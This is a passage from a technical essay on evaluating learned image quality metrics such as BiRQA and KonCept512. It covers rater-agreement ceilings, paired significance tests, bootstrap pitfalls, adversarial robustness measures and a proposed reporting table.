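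Lin and colleagues had crowd workers re-rate part of TID2013, an older full-reference dataset, and the new ratings had an SROCC of 0.923 with the original ones. BiRQA scores 0.959 on TID2013. A metric can agree with a dataset's ratings more closely than a second group of people does, probably because it also learns the habits of that dataset's raters. The comparison is approximate because the re-rated images came from only eight of the 25 originals.

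### What can a score near 0.99 on LIVE still show?

LIVE contains 779 distorted images, each with about 23 ratings. In the BiRQA paper, Gushchin and colleagues report an SROCC of 0.988 for BiRQA on LIVE, and 0.984 for both TOPIQ and AHIQ, another full-reference metric. If we assume an ICC of 0.68, taken from a laboratory study of a different dataset, the ceiling for LIVE is about 0.990. The ceiling would be 0.986 with an ICC of 0.60 and 0.993 with an ICC of 0.75, so the uncertainty in the ceiling is larger than the 0.004 gap between BiRQA and the other two metrics.

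An ICC taken from another dataset can also give the wrong limit. CSIQ has only five to seven ratings per image, so an ICC of 0.68 would imply a maximum correlation of about 0.96, but BiRQA scores 0.979 on CSIQ.

Repeating a rating study shows more directly what an SROCC of 0.99 means. *Banding vs. Quality* (2022) had viewers rate a set of videos again and found an SROCC of 0.989 between the old and new MOS. Some pairs of videos switched order, but none that differed significantly in both studies. When a metric reaches this level, its remaining ranking errors probably involve images that people can't rank reliably either.

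LIVE can still reveal a serious loss of accuracy. PSNR scores 0.873 on it, and the anchored version of BiRQA scores 0.978, 0.010 below the undefended version. A gap of 0.004 between leading metrics, however, is very weak evidence of which is better.

### Sampling error and paired tests

A different set of test images would give a different SROCC. For n unrelated images, the standard error is approximately

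SE ≈ (1 − ρ²) √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)),

where ρ is the SROCC. With an SROCC of 0.87 on 230 images, this is 0.019, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.91. Liu and colleagues tested their gradient penalty on a fifth of LIVE Challenge, or about 234 images. Their clean losses of 0.005 for MANIQA and 0.010 for DBCNN are smaller than one standard error.

That comparison is too pessimistic, because the defended and undefended versions scored the same images. If the test set happens to contain many difficult night photographs, both versions will do worse, and the difference between them will change much less. The Meng–Rosenthal–Rubin test, from *Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients* (1992), takes this into account. It first converts each correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose standard error hardly depends on r, and then computes

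Z = (z₁ − z₂) √((n − 3) / (2(1 − r₁₂)h)).

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two metrics' scores. The correction h is (1 − f·r̄²)/(1 − r̄²), where r̄² is the average of the two squared correlations with MOS and f = (1 − r₁₂)/(2(1 − r̄²)). The difference is significant at the 5% level if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The table shows how large a difference must be to reach significance when both SROCCs are near 0.87.

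| Test images | Separate images for each metric | Same images, r₁₂ = 0.90 | Same images, r₁₂ = 0.95 | Same images, r₁₂ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234 | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| 2,015 (KonIQ-10k test set) | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

The more similarly two metrics rank the images, the smaller the difference that the test can detect. HyperIQA's loss of 0.040 under the gradient penalty falls just short of significance in an unpaired test (Z = 1.9), but is clearly significant in a paired test if r₁₂ is 0.95 (Z = 4.2). DBCNN's loss of 0.010 is significant only if its two versions rank the photographs almost identically. MANIQA's loss of 0.005 isn't significant in any column, but this doesn't show that the penalty has no effect on accuracy. If r₁₂ is 0.95, the result is also compatible with a loss of 0.02.

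These thresholds are slightly too low for SROCC, because the test was designed for PLCC and ignores the extra sampling error of ranks.

### Retraining the same metric

A significance test on one pair of trained networks doesn't show whether the difference would reappear after retraining. Hosu and colleagues trained KonCept512 on ten random splits of KonIQ-10k, each with 7,000 training images. SROCC on the test images averaged 0.915, with a standard deviation of 0.006. Sampling error from 2,000 test images accounts for about 0.004 of that.

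They also tested the same networks on all of LIVE Challenge. SROCC still varied by 0.005. Every network was tested on the same photographs, so this variation came from training. Random starting weights alone can have a similar effect. In another of their experiments, two networks of identical design scored 0.921 and 0.916 because their final layers started from different random weights.

If the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.005 across runs, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.007, and a gap must reach about 0.014 to be significant. Five runs of each version would lower that threshold to about 0.007, and ten runs to about 0.005. Chistyakova and colleagues reported a clean loss of 0.012 for KonCept512 after adversarial training, which would be borderline if it came from one run of each version.

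Retraining noise is probably smaller when the defended metric is trained starting from the undefended one's weights, since the two then share much of their training. Adding a purification defense to a finished metric introduces no retraining noise, because the weights stay the same.

### What ITU-T P.1401 and later work recommend

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes guidance on comparing quality metrics as Recommendation P.1401. The current edition, *Methods, metrics and procedures for statistical evaluation, qualification and comparison* (2020), covers prediction error, outliers and PLCC, with significance tests for each. *Perceived Audiovisual Quality Modelling* (2018) describes the earlier edition's test for comparing two correlations, which converts both to z values and compares their difference with the 95% value of Student's t distribution. *Perceptual Image Quality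 Assessment through Spectral Analysis of Error Representations* (2018) applied this test to image metrics.

The usual form of the test treats the two correlations as if they came from separate images. It therefore misses many real differences between metrics that scored the same images, but a difference it finds significant is fairly safe to accept.

P.1401 also covers multiple comparisons. Comparing every pair among ten metrics takes 45 tests. At the 5% level, we would expect about two of these tests to look significant even if all ten metrics were equally good. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/45 ≈ 0.001.

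Another of its measures, the epsilon-insensitive error, allows for rater noise by counting only the part of a metric's error that lies outside the confidence interval of the MOS. With 30 raters and a rating spread of 20 points, that interval is about ±7 points, so an error of 5 points counts as zero and an error of 10 counts as 3.

Later work adds paired tests. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) uses the Meng–Rosenthal–Rubin test for SROCC and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for the size of the errors. The Wilcoxon test checks whether one metric's errors are consistently smaller than the other's on the same images. The paper treats the Wilcoxon result as significant when the p-value is below the effect size, instead of below a fixed level such as 0.05. With 300 images, that rule accepts p-values up to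 about 0.10, so I would use the fixed level.

*Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) compares 15 metrics and warns that even a large difference between two metrics' correlations may not be significant. This can happen when the dataset is small or the metrics rank images very differently.

### BiRQA's bootstrap on PIPAL

A bootstrap estimates sampling error without a formula. In the BiRQA paper, Gushchin and colleagues drew 23,200 images at random, with replacement, from a set of 23,200 PIPAL images, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They computed the difference in SROCC between two metrics on that sample and repeated this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. The comparison is paired because each draw keeps an image's MOS and both metrics' scores together.

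The table compares the bootstrap with the SROCC values in the paper's main results.

| Comparison on PIPAL | Bootstrap difference | Difference in main results |
|---|---|---|
| BiRQA over TOPIQ | 0.002 ± 0.000 | 0.822 − 0.813 = 0.009 |
| BiRQA over AHIQ | 0.003 ± 0.000 | 0.822 − 0.813 = 0.009 |
| BiRQA over its anchored version | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.822 − 0.809 = 0.013 |

Gushchin and colleagues call the gains over TOPIQ and AHIQ statistically significant but acknowledge that they are small. However, the paper's own rule requires a positive lower bound and a difference of at least 0.01, and both gains are smaller than 0.01. Gushchin and colleagues also write that anchored training adds "security almost for free". By the same rule, the loss of clean accuracy from anchored training is negligible in the bootstrap but counts in the main results.

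A different SROCC for undefended BiRQA could explain all three mismatches. If it was about 0.816 in the bootstrap instead of 0.822, every difference would match the main results to within 0.001. The difference between the anchored version and TOPIQ doesn't involve undefended BiRQA, and it already agrees closely, at 0.005 in the bootstrap and 0.004 in the main results. The bootstrap may have used a different training run, since the 0.006 gap is about as large as the variation Hosu and colleagues found between runs of KonCept512.

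The intervals also look too narrow. Under the paired formula, the half-width rounds to 0.000 only if BiRQA's and TOPIQ's scores correlate at about 0.998, which is very unlikely for two different networks that each correlate with MOS at about 0.82. If their scores correlated at a more plausible 0.95, the half-width would be about 0.0023, so the gain of 0.002 would not be significant and the gain of 0.003 would be barely significant.

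### Why resampling should follow the originals

The bootstrap treats the 23,200 images as unrelated, but the paper lists only 250 originals, each with roughly 100 distorted versions. If BiRQA handles foliage better than TOPIQ does, it may do better on every version of a forest photograph. Those versions then provide much less evidence than the same number of different photographs would.

A better bootstrap would draw 250 originals with replacement and include all the distorted versions of each. Some samples would contain the forest three times and others not at all, so the results would vary more. If c is the correlation between the contributions of two images from the same original, and each original has m versions, the interval widens by a factor of about

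√(1 + (m − 1)c).

With m = 100 and c = 0.05, the factor is 2.4, which would increase the half-width from 0.0023 to about 0.006. Neither of BiRQA's gains in the bootstrap would then be distinguishable from zero. The 0.007 drop in correlation from anchored training might still be distinguishable, because two versions of one metric probably rank images more alike than BiRQA and TOPIQ do. The value of c is a guess, and only resampling by original would show how much the interval widens.

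The problem is worse on KADID-10k, where a 20% test split contains about 2,000 images but only 16 originals. With the same c, those images provide about as much information as 280 unrelated ones. KonIQ-10k doesn't have this problem because its photographs are all different.

### When does a detectable difference matter?

With enough images, a test can detect a difference too small for any user to notice. One way to judge its size is to ask how often the metric ranks two randomly chosen images in the same order as the MOS. If scores and MOS follow a normal distribution, the probability is

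½ + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the PLCC, which we can calculate from the SROCC under the same assumption. Raising SROCC on PIPAL from 0.813 to 0.822 raises this probability from 80.9% to 81.4%, or one more correct pair in about 200. A gain of 0.002 would add one in about 900. The same difference matters more at high correlations. Anchored training lowers BiRQA's SROCC on KADID-10k from 0.954 to 0.941, which costs one correct pair in 80.

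Users rarely compare random pairs, though. A codec developer, for example, usually compares similar versions of the same picture, and a high overall SROCC is weak evidence that a metric can rank those correctly. Suppose that ten video clips each have three versions, and that the clips differ so much in quality that scores from different clips never overlap. A metric that ranks the clips correctly but reverses the three versions of every clip would still have an SROCC of 0.98. *JEVQA* (2026), which follows P.1401, therefore also tests whether a metric picks the better of two neighbouring encodes of the same source.

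Mohammadi and colleagues found a similar failure in a learned metric. They measured compression damage in just-noticeable differences (JNDs), where half of viewers can see a difference of one JND. Across 300 compressed images, TOPIQ had an SROCC of 0.763 and LPIPS had 0.867. On the 115 images with damage of up to one JND, TOPIQ's SROCC fell to 0.017, while LPIPS's fell only to 0.814. Correlations usually fall when the range of quality is narrow, but LPIPS's small drop shows that the narrow range alone can't explain TOPIQ's large one. For someone choosing near-lossless compression settings, the overall gap of 0.104 greatly understates the difference between the two metrics.

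Another approach is to ask how far apart two scores must be before viewers can reliably see a difference. ITU (2004) calls this minimum difference a video metric's "resolving power". A defence that left SROCC unchanged but doubled the required score difference would make the metric much less useful for tuning a codec.

Ordinary ratings may be too coarse to measure such small differences. *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference* (2026) compared original videos with versions at the first JND, set at the point where 75% of viewers were still satisfied. Ratings of the two versions differed significantly for only 10.7% of the source videos, probably because the study had few participants and the versions looked so similar. A developer would need many more ratings, or side-by-side comparisons, to find out whether a defence has made a metric worse at judging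 faint damage.

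## How should clean accuracy and robustness be reported together?

A metric that gives every image a score of 50 is useless, even though no attack can change its scores. A robustness figure therefore means little without the clean accuracy of the same trained network. The choice of robustness measure also matters, because common measures can rank the same metrics in opposite orders.

Shrinking all of a metric's scores towards the middle makes it look more stable than it is, because attacks change the scores less but can disturb the ranking just as easily. Dividing each change by the spread of the metric's clean scores corrects for this.

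### What each measure counts

The "typical" error or change in earlier sections is the RMSE, the root of the mean squared difference. Researchers compute RMSE and SROCC between a metric's scores after the attack and either the original MOS or the metric's own scores before the attack.

| Measure | What it compares | Better | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SROCC against MOS | Attacked scores and original MOS | Higher | A rise shared by all images |
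| RMSE against MOS | Attacked scores and original MOS | Lower | Which part of the error the attack caused |
| SROCC before and after | Clean and attacked scores | Higher | A shared rise, and whether the clean scores were right |
| RMSE before and after | Clean and attacked scores | Lower | Whether the clean scores were right |
| Mean gain | Average rise in score | Lower | Rises and falls that cancel out |
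| R score | Largest possible change and actual change | Higher | Large changes, if other images barely move |
| Integral robustness score | Gains with and without the defence | Higher | How weak the undefended metric was |

Zhang and colleagues introduced the R score. On a scale of 0 to 100, the version in the supplement by Liu and colleagues is the average over all images of

log( max(100 − f(x), f(x)) / |f(x′) − f(x)| ),

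where x′ is the attacked image. Their figures fit a base-10 logarithm. If an attack moves a score from 60 to 75, the largest possible change was 60 and the actual change was 15, so that image contributes log 4 ≈ 0.60.

The logarithm in R gives great weight to images whose scores hardly change. Suppose the largest possible change is 75 points for each of ten images. If an attack changes every score by 10 points, R is 0.88. If it changes nine scores by 30 points and the tenth by 0.0001, R rises to 0.95, although the RMSE nearly triples.

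Published versions of R also differ. *Robustness as Architecture* uses the attacked score in the first term, 100 − f(x′). For an image whose score rises from 30 to 60 under attack, this gives an R of 0.12 instead of 0.37, so R values from the two versions aren't comparable.

### How the measures disagree

The table shows four undefended metrics under the same universal perturbation, from the 2024 tests of gradient-norm regularisation by Liu and colleagues.

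| Metric | SROCC against MOS | RMSE against MOS | SROCC before and after | RMSE before and after | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.736 | 17.8 | 0.825 | 10.6 | 1.18 |
| DBCNN | 0.705 | 19.8 | 0.836 | 14.8 | 1.05 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.715 | 17.0 | 0.836 | 20.8 | 1.16 |
| MANIQA | 0.773 | 23.1 | 0.923 | 5.8 | 3.46 |

MANIQA is the most robust by four of the measures and the least robust by RMSE against MOS. Its scores were already far from the MOS before the attack, with an RMSE of 26.1, and the attack made them more accurate, probably because MANIQA tends to score images too low and the perturbation raises its scores. LinearityIQA, by contrast, has the smallest error against MOS but the largest change in its scores.

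MANIQA's R score is probably wrong. Its typical change is a little over half of HyperIQA's, which should make its R about 0.3 higher, but it is 2.3 higher. MANIQA's original scores run from 0 to 1. If the calculation combined them with limits of 0 and 100, R would be about 2 too high.

R and RMSE can also give conflicting results about whether a defence helps. The gradient penalty reduced LinearityIQA's RMSE under this perturbation from 20.8 to 19.4 points, but its R score fell from 1.16 to 1.10. Liu and colleagues attribute such conflicts to the extra weight R gives to images with very high or very low scores. But that weight can add at most log 2 ≈ 0.30 to an image's value, so the extra weight R gives to images whose scores hardly change is probably more important.

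The results for KonCept512 in *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) show a similar disagreement between defences, again under a universal perturbation.

| Defence | Clean SROCC | Mean gain | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.915 | 1.276 | −0.293 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.794 | 0.419 | 0.608 |
| Adversarial training | 0.815 | 0.633 | 0.488 |
| Architecture | 0.884 | 0.396 | 0.413 |

The architectural defence has the best (lowest) mean gain but the worst (lowest) R of the three defences. This could happen if the gradient penalty leaves many scores almost unchanged but lets a few rise a lot. The average would then be a poor guide for a contest organiser, because a cheat needs only one image with a badly inflated score.

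The right measure depends on how the quality metric is used. For ranking search results, it is SROCC against MOS. A service that rejects images below a fixed score needs the change in score, in points, and a contest organiser needs the largest score gains as well as the average gain.

### Attacks on scores and attacks on rankings

A test can also miss a weakness when the attack doesn't target what is being measured. For example, an attack that raises every score by 10 to 20 points may hardly change the ranking, so a measure based only on ranking may not detect it.

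In *Beyond Score Changes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed an attack that targets both the scores and the ranking. It first assigns each image a target score, chosen to reverse the ranking and move the scores far from their original values. It then perturbs each image until the metric gives roughly its target score. The target scores have to be well spread out, since otherwise small errors in reaching them could restore the original order. On LIVE Challenge, this attack made SROCC negative for all four metrics tested, including HyperIQA and MANIQA.

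An attacker who targets the ranking itself needs control of the whole image set, which is unrealistic for a single contestant or uploader. The attack is still useful for finding out how badly a ranking can fail. The attacks in the 2026 BiRQA paper by Gushchin and colleagues only try to raise scores, so an attack on the ranking might lower SROCC further. For single images, Zhang and colleagues found it easier to raise the scores of poor images and to lower those of good ones.

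### What the integral robustness score hides

The integral robustness score combines several perturbation budgets. The tester attacks the undefended and defended versions at 2, 4, 8 and 10/255, plots the average gain against the budget, and subtracts one area from the other:

score = area under the undefended curve − area under the defended curve.

Before this step, a small network maps each metric's scores onto the distribution of LinearityIQA's scores, so that gains are roughly comparable across metrics.

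Measuring improvement compares each metric with its own undefended version, so a very weak metric has more room to improve. In *Robustness as Architecture*, adversarial training reduces LinearityIQA's total gain under an eight-step attack from 1.821 to 1.373. KonCept512 has a gain of only 1.190 without any defence. The measured improvement would be 0.448 for LinearityIQA and zero for undefended KonCept512, even though the attack raises KonCept512's scores less.

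Gushchin and colleagues write that BiRQA is more robust than LPIPS and TOPIQ even without a defence, by 0.02 to 0.03 on the integral score. This probably describes the anchored versions, which differ by about 0.01 to 0.03, because an undefended metric always scores zero on this measure and the cells for undefended metrics are blank in their table.

The integral score can also rise even when the ranking under attack hardly improves. The table compares the score with the gain in SROCC for three ways of adversarially training BiRQA.

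| Training | SROCC gain, FGSM | Integral score, FGSM | SROCC gain, AutoAttack | Integral score, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.003 | 0.563 | 0.007 | 0.414 |
| Adjusted labels | 0.233 | 0.769 | 0.210 | 0.551 |
| Anchored | 0.264 | 0.810 | 0.247 | 0.612 |

Plain training gets more than two thirds of anchored training's integral score but almost none of its improvement in SROCC. Plain training may mainly have reduced a rise in scores shared by all images, which wouldn't change their ranking. Reporting both areas as well as their difference would show how far the defended metric's scores can still move.

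### Comparing defences at equal clean cost

If one defence has a clean SROCC of 0.92 and another has 0.85, the second may be more robust only because its developer chose a stronger setting. It is fairer to choose an acceptable drop in clean accuracy, tune each defence to that drop on separate images, and then compare robustness.

In 2024 experiments on KonCept512, researchers chose the amount of resizing and cropping so that clean SROCC roughly matched that of the adversarially trained metric. The last two columns give R under a ten-step attack.

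| Defence | Clean SROCC | R, non-adaptive attack | R, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.353 | – |
| Cropping | 0.909 | 0.552 | 0.465 |
| Resizing | 0.910 | 0.833 | 0.250 |
| Adversarial training | 0.913 | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| Adversarial training and mild resizing | 0.911 | 1.002 | 0.581 |
| Adversarial training and mild cropping | 0.913 | 0.901 | 0.770 |

Resizing and adversarial training lower clean SROCC by about the same amount, since the 0.003 difference between them is well within the variation between training runs. Resizing looks better when the attacker doesn't account for it. When the attacker does, the R score for resizing falls to 0.250, below that of the undefended metric, while adversarial training stays at 0.587.

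Adding mild cropping to adversarial training raises the adaptive R score to 0.770 with no further loss of clean SROCC. Testing each defence alone would not have shown this. If the cropping is random, the result depends on how many crops the attacker averaged over.

Two defences with equal SROCC on a whole dataset can still differ in accuracy on particular kinds of distortion. A developer who cares about near-lossless compression should match the defences' SROCC on faint distortions instead.

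Defences don't need to be matched when one has both higher clean accuracy and greater robustness. On BAPPS, BiRQA with DiffPure has an accuracy of 0.741 on clean images and 0.452 under AutoAttack, while Anchored BiRQA has 0.782 and 0.580. DiffPure does slightly better under Square Attack, 0.712 to 0.690, but that lead might disappear if the attack accounted for the purification.

### Curves over defence strength

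A single result per defence shows only one possible compromise between clean accuracy and robustness. *Robustness as Architecture* plots clean SROCC against the area under the gain curve, but it includes only one setting for each defence. A weaker gradient penalty might have kept more clean accuracy, and a stronger one might have given more protection. A developer can trace this trade-off by training the metric at several settings and plotting clean accuracy against robustness for each.

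A setting is not worth using if another has both better clean accuracy and better robustness. For example, with the gradient penalty on DBCNN, a step size of 0.01 gives a higher clean SROCC and a smaller score change under FGSM than a step size of 0.1.

Whether one setting is better than another on both clean accuracy and robustness depends on how robustness is measured. A step size of 1 gives slightly lower clean accuracy than 0.01, but its scores are slightly more stable under attack, so on a plot of score changes neither setting is better on both. On a plot of rankings, 0.01 is better on both, because a step size of 1 has a far lower SROCC under attack.

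As with purification, the final test needs images that played no part in choosing the setting.

### Curves over the perturbation budget

A second curve shows how robustness changes with the size of the attack. It can distinguish two defences that have the same integral score when one protects against faint perturbations and the other mainly against visible ones. If the integral score is based on straight lines between the results at the four attack budgets, 8/255 and 10/255 together receive half the weight. Many images attacked at those two budgets look worse than their originals, so their scores should change somewhat.

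The curve also helps to check the attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend extending the curve until the attack always succeeds. With a budget of about 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no metric could rank the pictures by their original quality. If SROCC against the original MOS stays high at that budget, the attack isn't working properly.

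The BiRQA paper plots SROCC for perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255, but only under FGSM. A curve for AutoAttack would be more informative, since at 8/255 it lowers the anchored metric's SROCC much further than FGSM does.

Attacks with the same budget can damage images by visibly different amounts. In Liu and colleagues' examples of a ten-step attack with a budget of 0.03, SSIM ranges from about 0.35 to 0.88. They therefore also plot HyperIQA's robustness against the SSIM of the attacked images. With the gradient penalty, HyperIQA's scores change less at every level of damage they tested.

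Comparing attacks at a single budget can mislead. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks computed on one image classifier and transferred to others. At a fixed budget, stronger attacks seemed more visible. When the researchers varied the budget and compared attacks with equal success rates, the stronger attacks were less visible on almost all measures. Similarly, a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness at one setting may only show that a developer tuned one defence more strongly than another.

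### Which attacks should a test include?

Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist for classifiers, but most of it applies to quality metrics. They stress that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. The most relevant points are:

- Attack the complete system, including any purification, and assume that the attacker knows how it works.
- Never rely on FGSM alone, or only on the attack used in training.
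- Include attacks of different kinds, such as one that needs no gradients and one transferred from a similar metric. I-FGSM and PGD are so similar that using both adds little.
- Double the number of steps and check that the attack doesn't improve.
- Check that iterated attacks beat one-step attacks, that larger budgets do more damage, and that white-box attacks beat black-box ones.

Tests of quality metrics often use too few attack steps. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on classifiers with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. The main attacks on KonCept512 described above used only eight or ten steps, so their results may overstate its robustness.

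They also recommend taking the most damaging attack for each image instead of averaging over attacks. Suppose one attack raises only half the scores, by 20 points each, and a second attack raises only the other half by the same amount. Each attack raises scores by 10 points on average, but an attacker who can try both gains 20 points on every image.

This rule works better for measuring score changes than for measuring ranking changes, because choosing the largest rise for every image could lift all scores by the same amount and leave SROCC unchanged. To test rankings, a tester can raise the scores of poor images and lower those of good ones, or use the attack from *Beyond Score Changes*.

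It's also risky to assume the attack with the best reputation is the strongest. On KADID-10k, AutoAttack lowers undefended BiRQA's SROCC to 0.350, but the older Carlini–Wagner attack, which also optimises the perturbation over many steps, lowers it to 0.295.

Later work has put even more emphasis on attacks designed for the defence being tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences by looking for possible weaknesses in each paper and its code, then building attacks to exploit them. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) extended the checklist to defences that run an optimisation for each input. None of the defences it tested clearly improved on an ordinary defended classifier, and some weakened the classifier they were meant to protect. A developer who adds purification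 to an adversarially trained metric should therefore also report the metric's results without it.

### Rewriting "almost for free"

Gushchin and colleagues base their statement that anchored training adds security "almost for free" on a clean loss of 0.007 SROCC on PIPAL. However, they tested robustness on KADID-10k and BAPPS, not on PIPAL. The cost and the benefit therefore come from different datasets, and probably from different trained networks. A better statement would take both from KADID-10k:

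On KADID-10k, anchored training lowers BiRQA's clean SROCC from 0.954 to 0.941, a loss of 0.013 with a sampling error of roughly ±0.007. Under the most damaging of four white-box attacks at 8/255, the anchored version's SROCC against the original MOS is 0.597, compared with 0.295 for the undefended version.

The sampling error is estimated with the paired formula, assuming that the two versions' scores correlate at 0.98 and that results for images from the same original correlate at 0.05. The estimate leaves out variation between training runs. Using the paper's second, lower figure for undefended BiRQA would reduce the loss to almost zero.

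The rewritten statement also distinguishes the two versions of BiRQA. The paper's abstract says that BiRQA matches or outperforms earlier metrics on five datasets and that its SROCC under attack rises sharply, so a reader could easily conclude that a single network does both. The accuracy claim describes the undefended network, while the improvement under attack comes from the anchored one. The table shows clean SROCC for each version.

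| Dataset | Best earlier metric | Undefended BiRQA | Anchored BiRQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.978 |
| CSIQ | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| TID2013 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.951 |
| PieAPP | 0.841 | 0.845 | 0.831 |
| PIPAL | 0.813 | 0.822 | 0.809 |

Undefended BiRQA is ahead of the best earlier metric on four of the five datasets, and anchored BiRQA is behind it on all five. The gaps are small, and many users would accept them in return for the extra robustness, but they shouldn't expect the anchored version to be as accurate as the undefended one.

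### A compact reporting table

A short table can hold the main results for one trained network and its undefended version. The right-hand column gives the values for anchored BiRQA on KADID-10k.

| Item | What to report | Anchored BiRQA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | SROCC and PLCC, undefended and defended | SROCC 0.954 → 0.941 |
| Uncertainty | Interval for the difference, and variation between training runs | About ±0.007 from sampling (estimate); variation between runs not given |
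| Attacks | Budget, number of steps, and the attacker's knowledge of the defence | Four white-box attacks at 8/255 |
| Ranking under attack | SROCC against MOS for the most damaging attack on each version | 0.295 → 0.597 |
| Score stability | Typical and largest changes, relative to the spread of clean scores | Not given |
| Labels | Original MOS or new ratings of attacked images | Original MOS |
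| Budget curve | Results from zero to a budget at which the attack always succeeds | FGSM only, up to 10/255 |
| Defence-strength curve | Clean accuracy and robustness at several settings | Not given |
| Computing cost | Training time and scoring time | Training 105 → 259 minutes; same network for scoring |
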